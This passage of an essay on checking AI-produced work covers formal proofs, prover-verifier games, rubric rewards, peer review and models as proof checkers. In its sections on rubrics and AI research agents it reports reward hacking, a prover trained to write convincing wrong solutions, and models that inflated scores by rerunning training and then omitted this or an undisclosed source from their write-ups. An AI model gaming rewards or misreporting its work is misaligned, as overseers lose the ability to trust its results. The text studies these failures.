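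A formal proof can also differ from the written argument published with it. Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argues that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written one. If so, this doesn't undermine the theorem that Lean checked, but readers can't treat the Lean check as a check of the written argument. Hansen also proves that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Like Turing's theorem, this rules out a method that works for every text, but it doesn't establish how often a careful translator gets a text right.

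Amster and colleagues built a tool to catch bad translations automatically. One model describes the formal statement in plain English without seeing the original request, and a second model compares that description with the request. The request is withheld from the first model because a model that has already read it tends to interpret the statement as matching it. In one case the request was to remove the front element of a list, but the first model described the statement as keeping "all elements except the last one", which made the mistake obvious.

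The test used 3,234 pairs of requests and formal statements in four formal languages. The score was the average of two rates, the share of faithful statements accepted and the share of unfaithful ones rejected. The tool scored between 87.9% and 93.1%, against 79.6% to 84.0% for a single model shown both texts. But on Lean, the tool accepted 11.6% of the unfaithful statements, almost three times the 4.1% accepted by a single model that also had a list of common mismatches. The tool still had the better average because it rejected fewer faithful statements, which is a less harmful mistake than accepting unfaithful ones.

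A proof can also be correct but teach people little. According to Physics World, the mathematician David Bessis argues that people can't always follow proofs verified in Lean, so mathematicians may lose the insight that a new proof usually brings.

### Answers written to be checked

Another approach is to train the generator to write answers that a weaker verifier can follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model only to get grade-school mathematics problems right. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became so strange that people given 45 seconds per solution got worse at telling which were correct.

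They then alternated between training two models. A small verifier learned to recognise correct solutions. A larger prover learned to play two roles, earning rewards for correct, convincing solutions in the helpful role and for incorrect, convincing ones in the sneaky role. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and the time-limited reviewers judged the helpful solutions more accurately and quickly. This suggests that a small model can stand in for a human reader. The training worked when the verifier was between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size, measured by training compute. It failed when the verifier was much smaller than that or as large as the prover, although better settings might have fixed this.

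Unfortunately, the method also improved the sneaky role. In a pilot study with some design flaws, people found its wrong solutions harder to spot as training went on. The helpful role solved about 60% of the problems on the researchers' benchmark, compared with about 80% for a model trained only for accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, used two models to avoid the legibility tax, which is the accuracy lost when a model is trained to write solutions that are easy to check. One model solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution in a form that is easy to check, keeping the same answer. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and 56.9% of the rewritten solutions were right, compared with 22.3% for a version of the older method. Kim and Lee did not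 test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

In both methods, the task becomes convincing a verifier trained to guard against tricks. The verifier learns from problems whose answers the researchers already know. Research strategy has no such set of problems, and nobody has shown that a verifier trained on school mathematics would help there.

### Rubrics

When there is no answer key, developers often give a judge a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain, and reward the model for each item its answer satisfies. This changes the model's task from giving good medical advice, for example, to satisfying as many of the criteria as possible.

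Training a model with rubrics can raise its rubric score while making its answers worse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a small model trained this way on medical questions. The share of rubric points it earned rose from 26.6% to 32.1%, but its score on separate criteria, which doctors had written to capture the most important decision in each case, fell from 54.1% to 26.0%. Told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the doctors' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long text.

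The researchers blame the way the points add up. Suppose a rubric has ten items worth one point each, and one of them is to say when the baby needs emergency care. An answer that covers only the other nine gets nine points, while an answer that covers only that item gets one. Before training, the researchers tested the reward by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the score by 0.9 points, and naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3.

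Grouping the criteria without rewording them, and giving credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group, recovered about a third of the loss. A fuller version, which also cancelled a group's points for faults such as delaying urgent care, raised the doctors' score to 36.8%, still well below the untrained model's 54.1%. The untrained model did better partly because it gave cautious answers, which missed most of the rubric. In writing tasks, AI judges without a rubric preferred the trained model almost every time, so the damage depends on the field.

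A better judge solves only part of the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared a weak and a strong judge during training. In medicine, a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the weak judge's newly awarded points early in training and 65% later. With the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. But even after training with the strong judge, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges that saw only the answers preferred the untrained one. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The strong judge applied the rubric well, but the rubric didn't cover accuracy, concision or relevance.

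### Waiting for the outcome

A client who is willing to wait can ask for a strategy memo that includes predictions with dates and probabilities. As each date passes, the client can score the prediction by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. An author who believes the probability is 80% can expect an average score of 0.16 by saying so and 0.20 by claiming certainty, so authors do best on average by stating the probability they believe.

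Checking the individual predictions in a strategy memo gives the client far more evidence than the success or failure of the whole plan. Under the assumptions in the earlier example, it takes about 37 decisions to tell a good strategist from a poor one. A memo with 40 predictions could supply that many results within a year if the predictions were independent, but they usually aren't, because most rest on the same view of the market.

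A client can make a strategy easier to check by asking its author for predictions and waiting to see whether they come true. But accurate predictions don't prove that the strategy is good, since an author can predict sales in Spain perfectly and still be wrong to recommend Spain over Portugal. Authors who choose their own predictions can also score well by picking easy ones, so the client has to decide which questions matter. Some questions take too long to settle for this method to help. For example, experts may still disagree in several years about whether an approach to alignment makes sense.

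### Who writes the check?

One view is that most open-ended work breaks down into parts with good checks. Kim argues that even when a whole problem has only a weak check, its subproblems often have strong ones, and an AI agent could devise those checks as it goes. Mathematicians already work this way, as Kevin Hartnett describes in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*. They use Lean to divide a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and reassemble them, confident that each is right. *LeanMarathon* (2026), a system that translates research papers into Lean, split the proofs in two papers into more than 300 pieces and proved them all. Splitting a proof also answers part of Keles's objection, because each piece is checked separately, so a failed attempt can still show progress.

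Others object that writing the check is itself the hard, open-ended part. Keles observes that no two people would write the same tests for the same system, because what counts as correct depends on what each of them wants. He adds that a perfect prover doesn't supply good theorems. Lahiri similarly says that only the user can judge whether a specification is right. Even *LeanMarathon* started with a separate file of the statements it had to prove.

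Mathematics suits the first view unusually well because logic fixes how the pieces combine. If every step of a proof is valid, the theorem holds. In most other work, someone has to choose the pieces and decide how to combine them. A retailer can check rents, wages and competitors in Spain one by one and still not know how much weight to give each, or whether it has missed something more important. In the medical experiment, changing only the rule for combining the criteria changed how good the advice was.

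Writing a check is often easier than the second view implies, because people can recognise a wrong example even when they can't write a complete specification. Lahiri gives the example of a request to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. This could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every repeated number, which gives 1, 3, 4. An AI system that writes both the program and its tests may make the same wrong guess in both, and the program will then pass the tests.

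A system called TiCoder looks for inputs for which candidate programs give different outputs and asks the user whether an output is right. It then discards the programs that conflict with the reply. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share who correctly judged whether AI-written code was right rose from 40% to 84%. The tasks were short benchmark problems where a user can spot a wrong output at a glance. Someone choosing between two research agendas can also look for the points where they conflict, but may have to do the research to find out which is right.

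## How well do people check research and engineering work?

Peer reviewers routinely judge research in a small fraction of the time it took to do, and Leike used this as evidence that evaluation is easier than generation. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, he estimated that a paper for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviewers spend three hours each judging it. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they made the same decision on 77% of them. Leike thought this remarkable because writing the papers had taken about a hundred times as much effort as reviewing them.

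### What two committees agreed on

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions (166 and 882 papers) to two committees that decided separately. According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers, and half of the variation in reviewers' scores was subjective.

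Committees that picked papers at random would also agree on most of them, because both would reject most papers. If two committees accept the same number of papers and disagree on 23% of all papers, the first alone accepts 11.5% and the second alone accepts another 11.5%. These are about half of the papers each committee accepts, so each must accept about 22.5% of all papers. Committees that accepted 22.5% at random would both accept about 5% of papers (0.225²) and both reject about 60% (0.775²), so they would agree on about 65%.

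| Out of 1,000 papers | Real committees | Random committees |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 110 | about 50 |
| Both reject | 660 | about 600 |
| They disagree | 230 | about 350 |

Statisticians often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For the two committees, it is (0.77 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.34, which is modest but better than chance. A paper that one committee accepted had about a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 15% for a paper that the first had rejected.

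Leike also wrote that the committees agreed 94% of the time about the papers chosen for special presentation. If that figure covers all the papers, chance alone could produce it, because two committees that each picked 3% of the papers at random would both pass over about 94% of them.

We can estimate the committees' error rates from their agreement with a simple model. Suppose that 22.5% of submissions are good, and that the committees are equally skilled and make mistakes independently. To match the results, each committee must accept about 68% of the good papers and 9% of the others, so about a third of the papers it accepts are not good. If the conference accepted only papers that both committees approved, it would accept less than 1% of the papers that are not good, and about 94% of the accepted papers would be good. That would take 24 hours of reviewing per paper, still a small fraction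 of 1,000 hours. On these assumptions, Leike is right that short reviews can sort papers well, although requiring two approvals would reject more than half of the good ones.

The model fails if both committees make the same mistakes, and agreement can't show whether they do. Both might like a paper because it is well written or on a fashionable subject. NeurIPS tells reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line, and Kirgis and colleagues add that conferences match papers to reviewers automatically, so many reviewers are inexperienced or work on something else. Two such committees could easily agree to accept a paper with a wrong result. The organisers of the 2014 experiment later checked how often the papers had been cited, and found that reviewers' scores predicted citations for the rejected papers but not for the accepted ones. They concluded that the process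 was good at identifying poor papers but not good ones.

Leike was careful to claim only that evaluation is easier than generation for the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS. Success at that task means getting reviewers' approval, so the experiment can't show whether reviewers recognise sound research.

Because reviewing is noisy, developers can also get bad papers accepted by submitting many of them. Under the model above, a developer who submits ten bad papers has about a 60% chance of getting at least one accepted. Kirgis and colleagues warn that developers of AI research systems can report the acceptances and never mention the failures. An acceptance means little unless the number of submissions is known. In 2025 the company Sakana submitted three papers by its AI Scientist system to a conference workshop, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. Sakana disclosed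 all three submissions.

### Errors that reviewers miss

A more direct test is to plant errors in a paper and count how many of them reviewers find. In a study published in 2008, the *British Medical Journal* sent test papers, each with nine major errors, to 607 of its reviewers. They found an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper, or 29%, and a short training course made little difference on later papers.

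If four reviewers each caught 29% of the errors independently, together they would catch about 75%. But the reviewers noticed some errors far more often than others, so a second or third reviewer tends to find the same ones as the first. The reviewers most often noticed flaws in how a trial assigned patients to treatments. The average reviewer missed more than two-thirds of the errors, even though nobody was trying to hide them and medical reviewers know that such errors are common.

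Reviewers' time becomes the main obstacle when machines write the papers. Between January and April 2026, Project APE at the University of Zurich generated 1,000 economics papers on the effects of taxes, laws and other policies. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) write in *Verifying the Verifiers* that the project couldn't afford skilled people to review them all. At Leike's figure of 12 hours per paper, reviewing them would take 12,000 hours, or about seven years of full-time work for one person.

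They therefore measured how well AI systems find errors in such papers. Early in 2025, the first models trained to reason at length found about 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found about five in six, and in July one found 99%. However, models find a smaller share when a paper contains several errors, and the 99% covers only types of error that the researchers had listed in advance.

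People still do some of the checking. A human expert judged whether the errors a model reported were real, which is the division of labour that Leike and Christiano proposed. But the models' stated confidence is too inaccurate to show which papers don't need human review, so someone still has to choose which papers to check.

Engineers can automate more of their checking with tests, but people still write and select those tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular set of programming problems, are broken.

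### Write-ups that oversold a method

AI systems now produce research that people have to check without knowing in advance what is wrong with it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a new way of training language models. The researchers compared the results with those of SDPO, a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time. Neither had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

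Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement over an existing baseline when the researchers compared scores after similar amounts of training time and counted only the changes that the task allowed. Without those adjustments, the figure was 35%, but the method also made training much slower. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models had inflated their scores by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best result. Training involves randomness, so even a useless method's scores vary slightly between runs. If the scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true level. This is the selection problem from the earlier section on verifiers, with a benchmark score in place of a reviewer.

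The researchers found this by reading the models' working notes, where Fable 5 had described the repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Its final write-up mentioned these runs only in passing and only for some of the scores, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups described the new methods in detail, though these had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they were based on.

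Owen and Bye say that the write-ups weren't directly untrue. The problem was what the models left out, so a reviewer who checked each sentence could have found little wrong. The team had to check every result, which Owen and Bye say undercuts the value of using AI for research.

Epoch AI's researchers had a numerical score, knew how much a good method could gain, and could read the notes. Most people who delegate research would lack these advantages. A reviewer with only the score could still have caught the inflation by training the method again with a new random seed. That takes one extra run, much less than the models used to find the method. The extra run would not have shown whether the method was new.

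Novelty was hard to judge even with the notes. GPT-6 Astra, a later model whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, got the highest score in the experiment. It built its method from a partial reconstruction of SDPO without disclosing this. Its search for "SDPO" in the code it was given made the source fairly clear, but someone who didn't know the SDPO paper and saw only the write-up could have thought the method was original. Astra still scored below the original method, as did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper.

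### Two papers that their reviewers rejected

Epoch AI's task had a score to improve. Kirgis and colleagues wanted to test research that has no such score, and they didn't trust blind peer review to grade it. They gave AI agents the main questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and asked original authors to grade the results, a method they call shadow evaluation. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when new data no longer resemble the data a prediction model was built for.

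The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra money for computing. They did all the engineering with almost no help, although the team had to repair one fault in the software that ran them. They reviewed the literature, fixed faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers.

The papers got a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to those the original authors had tried first, but dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data and presented the failures as findings. In the data-detection project, the agent tested several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and argued that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Both graders also found the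 writing hard to follow, even after the team had asked the agents to make it clearer.

Experts could see from reading the papers that the evidence didn't support the conclusions, so they didn't have to search for a hidden mistake. But they had already spent months on the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues say that grading of this depth takes experts days, which is why they could study only two papers. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, add that the team spent over a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs to find out why the agents had failed. Rejecting a poor paper can therefore take much less time than finding out how to get a better one.

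The agents could also ask AI reviewers to check their drafts. One reviewer was a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper and a review form, and it never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The AI reviewers raised many of the faults that the human experts later found, such as the hand-picked data, but listed them among many minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. One outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its opinion in their final reports.

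Kirgis and colleagues can't say how accurate the AI reviewers were, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. The copy's usual verdict of "weak reject" was too lenient, and harsher reviews might have persuaded the agents to start again.

Unlike Epoch AI, the team found no significant attempts to inflate results. The agents dropped attractive claims when tests went against them. Subagents, which handled parts of the task, invented or misreported a result five times, but the main agent had instructions to double-check and caught all five. The difference from Epoch AI's findings may come from the tasks, because an agent scored on a number can easily rerun an experiment until the number rises, while these agents were judged only on a review form.

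The study has some clear weaknesses. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own approach to the question. Kapoor and Narayanan are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The team tried to guard against bias by recruiting collaborators with other views and releasing the reviews and many of the logs. In a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the agent again ran experiments too small to support its conclusions and added nothing new. It used up its budget in just over two days, whereas the earlier agents had left more than half of theirs unspent. Stronger models have come out since then, so the results are weak evidence about what agents can do now, but they are better evidence about how people catch such failures.

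### Reading a proof that a machine wrote

Mathematics should be the easiest kind of research to check, since a proof contains all the reasons for its conclusion. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that this maximum grows only slightly faster than n, eventually staying below n^(1+ε) for any fixed ε above zero. In May 2026 OpenAI had a disproof written by an AI model. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs for some fixed ε above zero, however large n becomes.

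Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a shorter version of the proof and nine mathematicians' comments on it. In their explicit example, ε is about 6 × 10^−38. With an ε that small, n^(1+ε) reaches twice n only at about 2^(1.6 × 10^37) points, so somebody had to read the proof to confirm the result, because nobody could do it by drawing points and counting.

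Daniel Litt, one of the nine, checked the original proof at OpenAI's request because he knew the number theory it uses. He was soon convinced. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, said he lacked the background to assess the proof in detail. Checking the proof was quick for a reader who already had the right knowledge, and OpenAI had to know whom to ask.

Victor Wang, another of the nine, said checking was relatively smooth because the complete argument fits in a few pages for a reader who has taken a graduate course or two in algebraic number theory. He thought people might have been less willing to spend time on the details if the final version had been somewhat longer. The argument was this short, and so easier to check, partly because of human work. The model's proof used many prime numbers, and Will Sawin found after reading it that one is enough.

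#### Could the reviewers have found it themselves?

Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if the experts who studied the AI's solution had come together a month earlier to look for a counterexample to the conjecture, they would have found one in about the time they spent reading and thinking about the solution. They didn't do so because nobody had a reason to assemble them or to suspect that the conjecture was false.

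Jacob Tsimerman's experience counts against this. He had tried to build a counterexample with similar tools and had considered the step that turned out to be crucial, but it looked so difficult that he did not pursue it. He warned that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious. But he worked only briefly and mostly alone, so his failure doesn't refute a claim about a whole team.

Gowers suggested a measure of difficulty that helps to explain the disagreement. Suppose an expert needs k bits of hints, such as "look for a counterexample", before they can work out the rest of a proof in time t. The difficulty of the proof is then roughly 2^k + t, because an expert without the hints would have to try all 2^k possible sequences of them. A finished proof supplies all the hints, so a reader needs only about t. Finding a proof is therefore much harder than checking it when k is large,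 and about as hard when k is small.

Gowers guessed that the hints for this proof would be fairly short. But the first hint, to try to disprove the conjecture, mattered a great deal because that had never occurred to him. Wood's imagined team starts with that hint and a second one, a list of the right experts. Both came from the AI's proof. Her claim is therefore plausible for people who already know where to look, but it doesn't show that reading the proof was as hard as finding it.

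#### Proofs that only look right

Wood also pointed out that this success doesn't show how often AI systems have wrongly claimed to have a proof. She expects that it will often be easier for an AI system to convince people it has a proof than to find a correct one, and she thinks mathematicians aren't ready for this. Even specialists who are trying to be careful publish wrong proofs, as with the theorem about debate that three other researchers had to repair. If AI systems submit many more proofs, more wrong ones will pass even if reviewers are as careful as they are now.

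Checking that every step of a proof is valid does not show whether the paper credits earlier work properly or teaches mathematicians anything new. Wood noted that the AI's paper did not properly cite closely related earlier work. Thomas Bloom's answer to whether it had taught mathematicians anything new was a moderate yes. It showed that number theory has more to offer this kind of geometry than people had suspected, but it introduced no powerful new geometric tools.

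### More papers than reviewers

The unit distance proof had the attention of nine mathematicians, several of them famous. Most papers get far less, and the number of papers is growing quickly. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. Its organisers expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. The list STOC has since published contains 1,665.

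The committee has 99 members. At three reviews per paper, each member would be responsible for about 24 reviews for 800 papers and about 50 for 1,665. Members can pass papers on to outside reviewers, but those reviewers come from the same small field and get requests from other conferences. Machine learning has the same problem on a larger scale. The ICLR conference received 20,000 submissions for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. At 12 hours per paper, reviewing all 60,000 would take 720,000 hours, or about 400 years of full-time work.

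STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* presents the new rules as a response to AI tools, which have made it much easier for people to write papers that make progress on important problems without understanding the problem, the field or why anybody cares about it. The committee fears more papers than it can discuss properly, more mediocre papers from people who don't know the field's standards, and talks by authors who can't answer basic questions about their own results. It calls the rules experiments.

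STOC allows each person to be an author on at most five submissions. This stops one person from submitting dozens of machine-written papers, but it doesn't limit the total, since more people can each submit a few. Reviewers see the authors' names because the committee wants people to stand behind their work. All submissions are public from the start, partly to discourage unfinished drafts and partly so that reviewers can put them into AI systems without breaking confidentiality. Authors may also use AI if they disclose any substantial use, but every listed author must be human and responsible for the paper.

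STOC's most unusual rule requires a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the work. The *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk, and the author must be visible. The video can't correct an error or supply a proof missing from the paper. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

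The video lets reviewers spend half an hour judging the author's understanding before they spend days on the proof. This is a sensible use of their time if authors who understand their results make fewer mistakes. That connection is weaker than it used to be. A person who invented a proof nearly always understood it, but an author can now study an AI system's proof well enough to give a good talk and still miss the step that fails. The test can also fail an author who explains badly but has a correct and important theorem. The committee has a reason to reject such papers anyway, since it also wants people to learn from the conference's speakers. Authors will hear its decisions in February 2027.

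## Do AI models check answers better than they produce them?

Committees with more submissions than they can read will hand some of the checking to AI systems. The results will depend on how well those systems check, and a system's skill at checking can differ a lot from its skill at doing the work. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. If models check better than they produce, a model can improve its own work by writing many answers and keeping those it approves, and a weaker model may be able to supervise a stronger one.

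Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish factual, computational and aesthetic gaps between checking and producing. A factual gap is the difference between recognising a fact and recalling it, as when someone who has forgotten a name can still pick it out of a list. A computational gap occurs in problems like 3-SAT, where testing a solution takes far less work than finding one. An aesthetic gap is the difference between seeing that Shakespeare's prose is brilliant and being able to write like him. Researchers can measure factual and computational gaps by counting right and wrong answers, but there is no objective measure of aesthetic quality or of the quality of much open-ended work.

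### Recalling a fact and recognising it

Davidson and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When they asked for a score, the model was right about half the time. When they proposed a score and asked whether it was correct, the model accepted 80% of the true scores and rejected 88% of the false ones. If two friends disagree about a score and one is right, the model will therefore accept only the right score about 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only the wrong one about 2% of the time. Otherwise it will accept both or neither.

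Comparing the 50% for recall with the 84% average for recognition exaggerates the gap, because guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions right but almost never produces the score of a game. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect checking scores 100, the model's checking scores 68, which is still higher than its recall, but by 18 points instead of 34. The gap also depends on how plausible the false answers are, since rejecting "The capital of France is Banana" takes much less knowledge than rejecting "The capital of France is London."

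A model can even pick the right answer without seeing the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to answer multiple-choice tests from the options alone. It got 41% right on MMLU-Pro, a widely used test with ten options per question, where guessing would get 10%. On a test with two options it got 83%. The wrong options evidently look different from the right ones, so any gap between checking and producing that is measured with multiple-choice questions may partly reflect poorly written wrong options.

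The gap between recognising a fact and recalling it changes as a model learns. Davidson and colleagues invented facts, such as a cure for a disease that doesn't exist, and trained eight open models on sentences stating them. The models could recognise the facts before they could recall them, and the gap usually closed with more training. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, recall collapsed while recognition declined more slowly. GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models showed a similar pattern on real facts, with the largest gaps on facts that have been written about a moderate amount and small gaps on obscure or very well covered ones.

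Recognition also failed in a way that recall did not when the researchers replaced one of the invented facts with a new version. The models gave the new answer when asked but still accepted the old one as correct. Similarly, on the weekly American music charts, models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same position a week earlier or later than at rejecting another song from the top ten. A model that checks facts may therefore accept claims that are no longer true.

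### Learning to check without learning to solve

A language model assigns a probability to every answer it could write. Developers can score an answer by comparing its probability before and after training, treating an increase as approval. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can judge answers well this way without being good at writing them, even though approving of an answer means becoming more likely to write it.

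Suppose a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct answer to a hard problem, and training makes every correct answer ten times likelier relative to every wrong one. If the model scores answers by how much training changed their probability, it now scores every correct answer above every wrong one and can tell them apart perfectly. But its chance of writing a correct answer is still only about one in 100 million. In the general theorem, the score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one. Making correct answers score at least δ higher than wrong ones requires raising the chance of writing a correct answer by a factor of at most e^(δ/β), however hard the problem is.

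Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Finding one is an NP-complete problem. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on pairs of routes, only one of which was a Hamiltonian cycle. On new pairs, the model scored the real cycle higher 99.3% of the time, but it could not write a correct cycle for any network, including those it had trained on.

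The theorem shows that a model can be good at checking answers and very bad at producing them, but it doesn't show that training will make a model good at checking. The experiment shows that training can do so when the answer contains everything needed to check it, as a route or a finished sudoku does. A proof written in ordinary prose is harder to check because each step may rely on facts and arguments that the author left out.

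### Hard2Verify

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how well models check such proofs. They took 80 problems from recent mathematics competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve them in numbered steps. They kept 200 of the solutions, with 1,860 steps in total, and had people with mathematical training grade every step. A step counted as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked enough justification or relied on an earlier mistake. By this standard, 58% of the steps were right.

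The grading took more than 500 hours, or about two and a half hours per solution, including several rounds of review. Gemini 2.5 Pro took at most about 15 minutes to write each one. Checking these solutions was probably still easier for a person than solving olympiad problems, but it took about ten times as long as the model took to write them.

The researchers then had 29 models grade the same solutions. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right steps a model accepts and the share of wrong steps it rejects. A model that gives every step the same grade scores 50%.

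| Model checking the solutions | Each step | Whole solution | First wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5% | 89.7% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4% | 85.7% | 52.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.1% | 83.9% | 64.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 78.2% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.2% | 58.9% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.3% | 57.0% | 49.4% |

Judging whether a whole solution is correct is easier than finding its first mistake, because a model gets credit for rejecting a bad solution even if it flags the wrong step.

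The weak models failed by accepting nearly everything. Judging from its scores, GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of the right steps and 86% of the wrong ones. By the earlier formula for accepted answers, about 61% of the steps it accepted were right, barely more than the 58% of all steps that were right. Longer reasoning helped the smaller open models a lot, but taking a majority vote over many quick judgements from one model barely helped.

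Pandit and colleagues also had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check their own solutions. For almost every problem, the share of steps a model graded correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. The researchers took this as a hopeful sign that a verifier may not need to be as powerful as the model it checks.

The two shares are not comparable, however, because a verifier can match the author's score without checking anything. If six steps in a ten-step solution are right, a verifier that approves every step agrees with the experts on six. It beats the author if it rejects more wrong steps than right ones. Finding one mistake can also earn credit for several steps, since every later step that relies on the mistake is wrong too. When most solutions are wrong, a verifier scores even higher by rejecting everything. Only four of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were entirely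 right, so a verifier that rejected all of them without reading them would be correct 94% of the time. The result therefore doesn't show that checking a proof is easier for a model than writing one.

### Better provers are not always better checkers

Newer models also make many mistakes when they check proofs. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts mark 888 AI-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-level mathematics. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 accepted 78.9% and rejected 73.3%. GPT-5.5's figure for invalid proofs fell to 55.1% when rejections counted only if they came with a sound explanation of the error, so about a quarter of its correct rejections had a wrong or incomplete reason. The team had kept proofs on which another model's verdicts were inconsistent, so these scores are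 probably lower than they would be on typical proofs.

GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs, nearly always because it was too strict. It treated ordinary omissions and harmless notation as serious errors.

For 31 of the doctoral-level problems, the researchers tested 11 model versions as both provers and checkers. The better provers rejected more of the invalid proofs, with a rank correlation of 0.78 (1 means the rankings match exactly). But they tended to accept fewer of the valid ones, so the correlation between proving and overall checking was only 0.21. GPT-5.5 was the best prover, with a score of 62, while the best checker, GLM-5.2, scored 36 as a prover.

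Some models are better at proving than at checking. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) cite a finding that Google's Gemini Deep Think won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad but was only 50% accurate at grading olympiad proofs.

#### Checking improves with training and instructions

Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 expert markings, plus repaired versions of faulty proofs. They ran it eight times on each proof and accepted the proof only if the model judged it valid all eight times. On 94 proofs it had not seen, the model scored 82.1 and GPT-5.5 scored 70.6 on a measure that rewards both accepting valid proofs and rejecting invalid ones. The experts' work was expensive, but developers pay for it only once.

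A model's accuracy at checking answers also depends on its instructions. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested six models on human-graded competition proofs in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for the small Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A prompt demanding strict step-by-step checks cut GPT-5.2's accuracy by 27.3%, mainly because it made the model reject correct proofs.

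Naik and colleagues found that a judge often approved a flawed proof after repeating its faulty reasoning or supplying a missing argument itself. One of their prompts uses this tendency by telling the model to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was substantial. They combined 12 runs with varied prompts and accepted a proof if at least eight approved it. On one benchmark, this raised Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2%, above GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is good evidence that a fairly small model can check competition mathematics as well as much larger ones can.

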